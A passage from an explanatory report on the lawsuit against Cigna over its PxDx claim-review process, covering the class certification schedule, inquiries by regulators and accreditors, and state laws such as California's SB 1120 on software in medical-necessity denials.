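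Abdulhussein Abbas left the case on 12 August. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) gives no reason and does not affect the other plaintiffs' claims. His departure leaves Dababneh as the only named plaintiff with a California claim. If Cigna could show that she is unsuitable to represent the class, for example because her plan was self-funded, the plaintiffs might need to find another representative or lose the claim that depends most on the doctors' speed.

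The plaintiffs' request for class certification should be the first detailed public account of the documents and testimony. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) set the deadline for filing it as 22 August 2026. After one extension, the two sides proposed moving the deadline to 29 October so that Cigna's last corporate representative could testify first. By early December, no copy appeared to be public. The plaintiffs may have filed it with the evidence sealed, or the court may have changed the date again.

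Under the proposed schedule, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March, so a decision on the class is unlikely before spring. Both sides told the court in 2025 that they expected to ask for summary judgment after that decision. Summary judgment would be the judge's first chance to compare the logs, testimony and documents with what the plaintiffs alleged.

### Regulators and accreditors

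An insurance commissioner can examine a company's claims directly, without having to find a plaintiff with the right letter or persuade a judge to certify a class. The Labor Department can do the same for employer plans, including the self-funded ones that state insurance laws mostly don't cover.

State insurance regulators began asking about PxDx soon after the ProPublica article, and the chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna in May 2023. A Labor Department official has since said the department was looking into whether insurers' doctors review cases fairly, but he was discussing mental health coverage. Neither the department nor any state regulator appears to have published a finding or a penalty over PxDx.

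That silence is weak evidence in Cigna's favour. Regulators may have looked at the process and found it lawful, but they also close inquiries without announcing them, and some may still be open. Regulators had told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, and Cigna's own description of PxDx does not include that step.

Two private organisations, URAC and NCQA, accredit health insurers and set their own standards for decisions about medical necessity. They can withdraw accreditation, which some employers and states look for, but they cannot order an insurer to pay a claim. Neither appears to have announced any action against Cigna over PxDx.

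### Whether any law sets a minimum time

Since ProPublica's article, several states have passed laws on the use of software in coverage decisions. Bloomberg Government lists California, Colorado and Utah among the states that have tried to curb abuses of automated systems through transparency and other safeguards.

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying care on the grounds of medical necessity. Cigna describes PxDx as software, so its claim that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm would not help it much under this law. The law also covers reviews done after treatment.

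SB 1120 requires the doctor to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. It sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide in a day. Doctors who saw only two codes and a coverage policy would struggle to meet the requirement, however long they took. If the history was on the screen, a doctor who barely glanced at it could still claim to have complied, and a regulator might need computer logs to prove otherwise.

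The older state laws that allow only doctors or other clinicians to issue denials, such as those of Minnesota and Oklahoma, set no minimum review time either, and no state appears to have set one. The time limits in claims law are maximums that stop insurers from taking too long. A plan governed by ERISA generally has up to 30 days to deny a bill, and the federal claims rule does not prevent it from doing so in one second.

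Speed targets like Debby Day's also appear to be lawful in themselves. A federal rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids most health plans from basing pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a reviewer is to support denials. Cigna's productivity score gave equal credit for approvals and denials, so it probably complied with the rule as written, even if doctors could reach 70% faster by denying.
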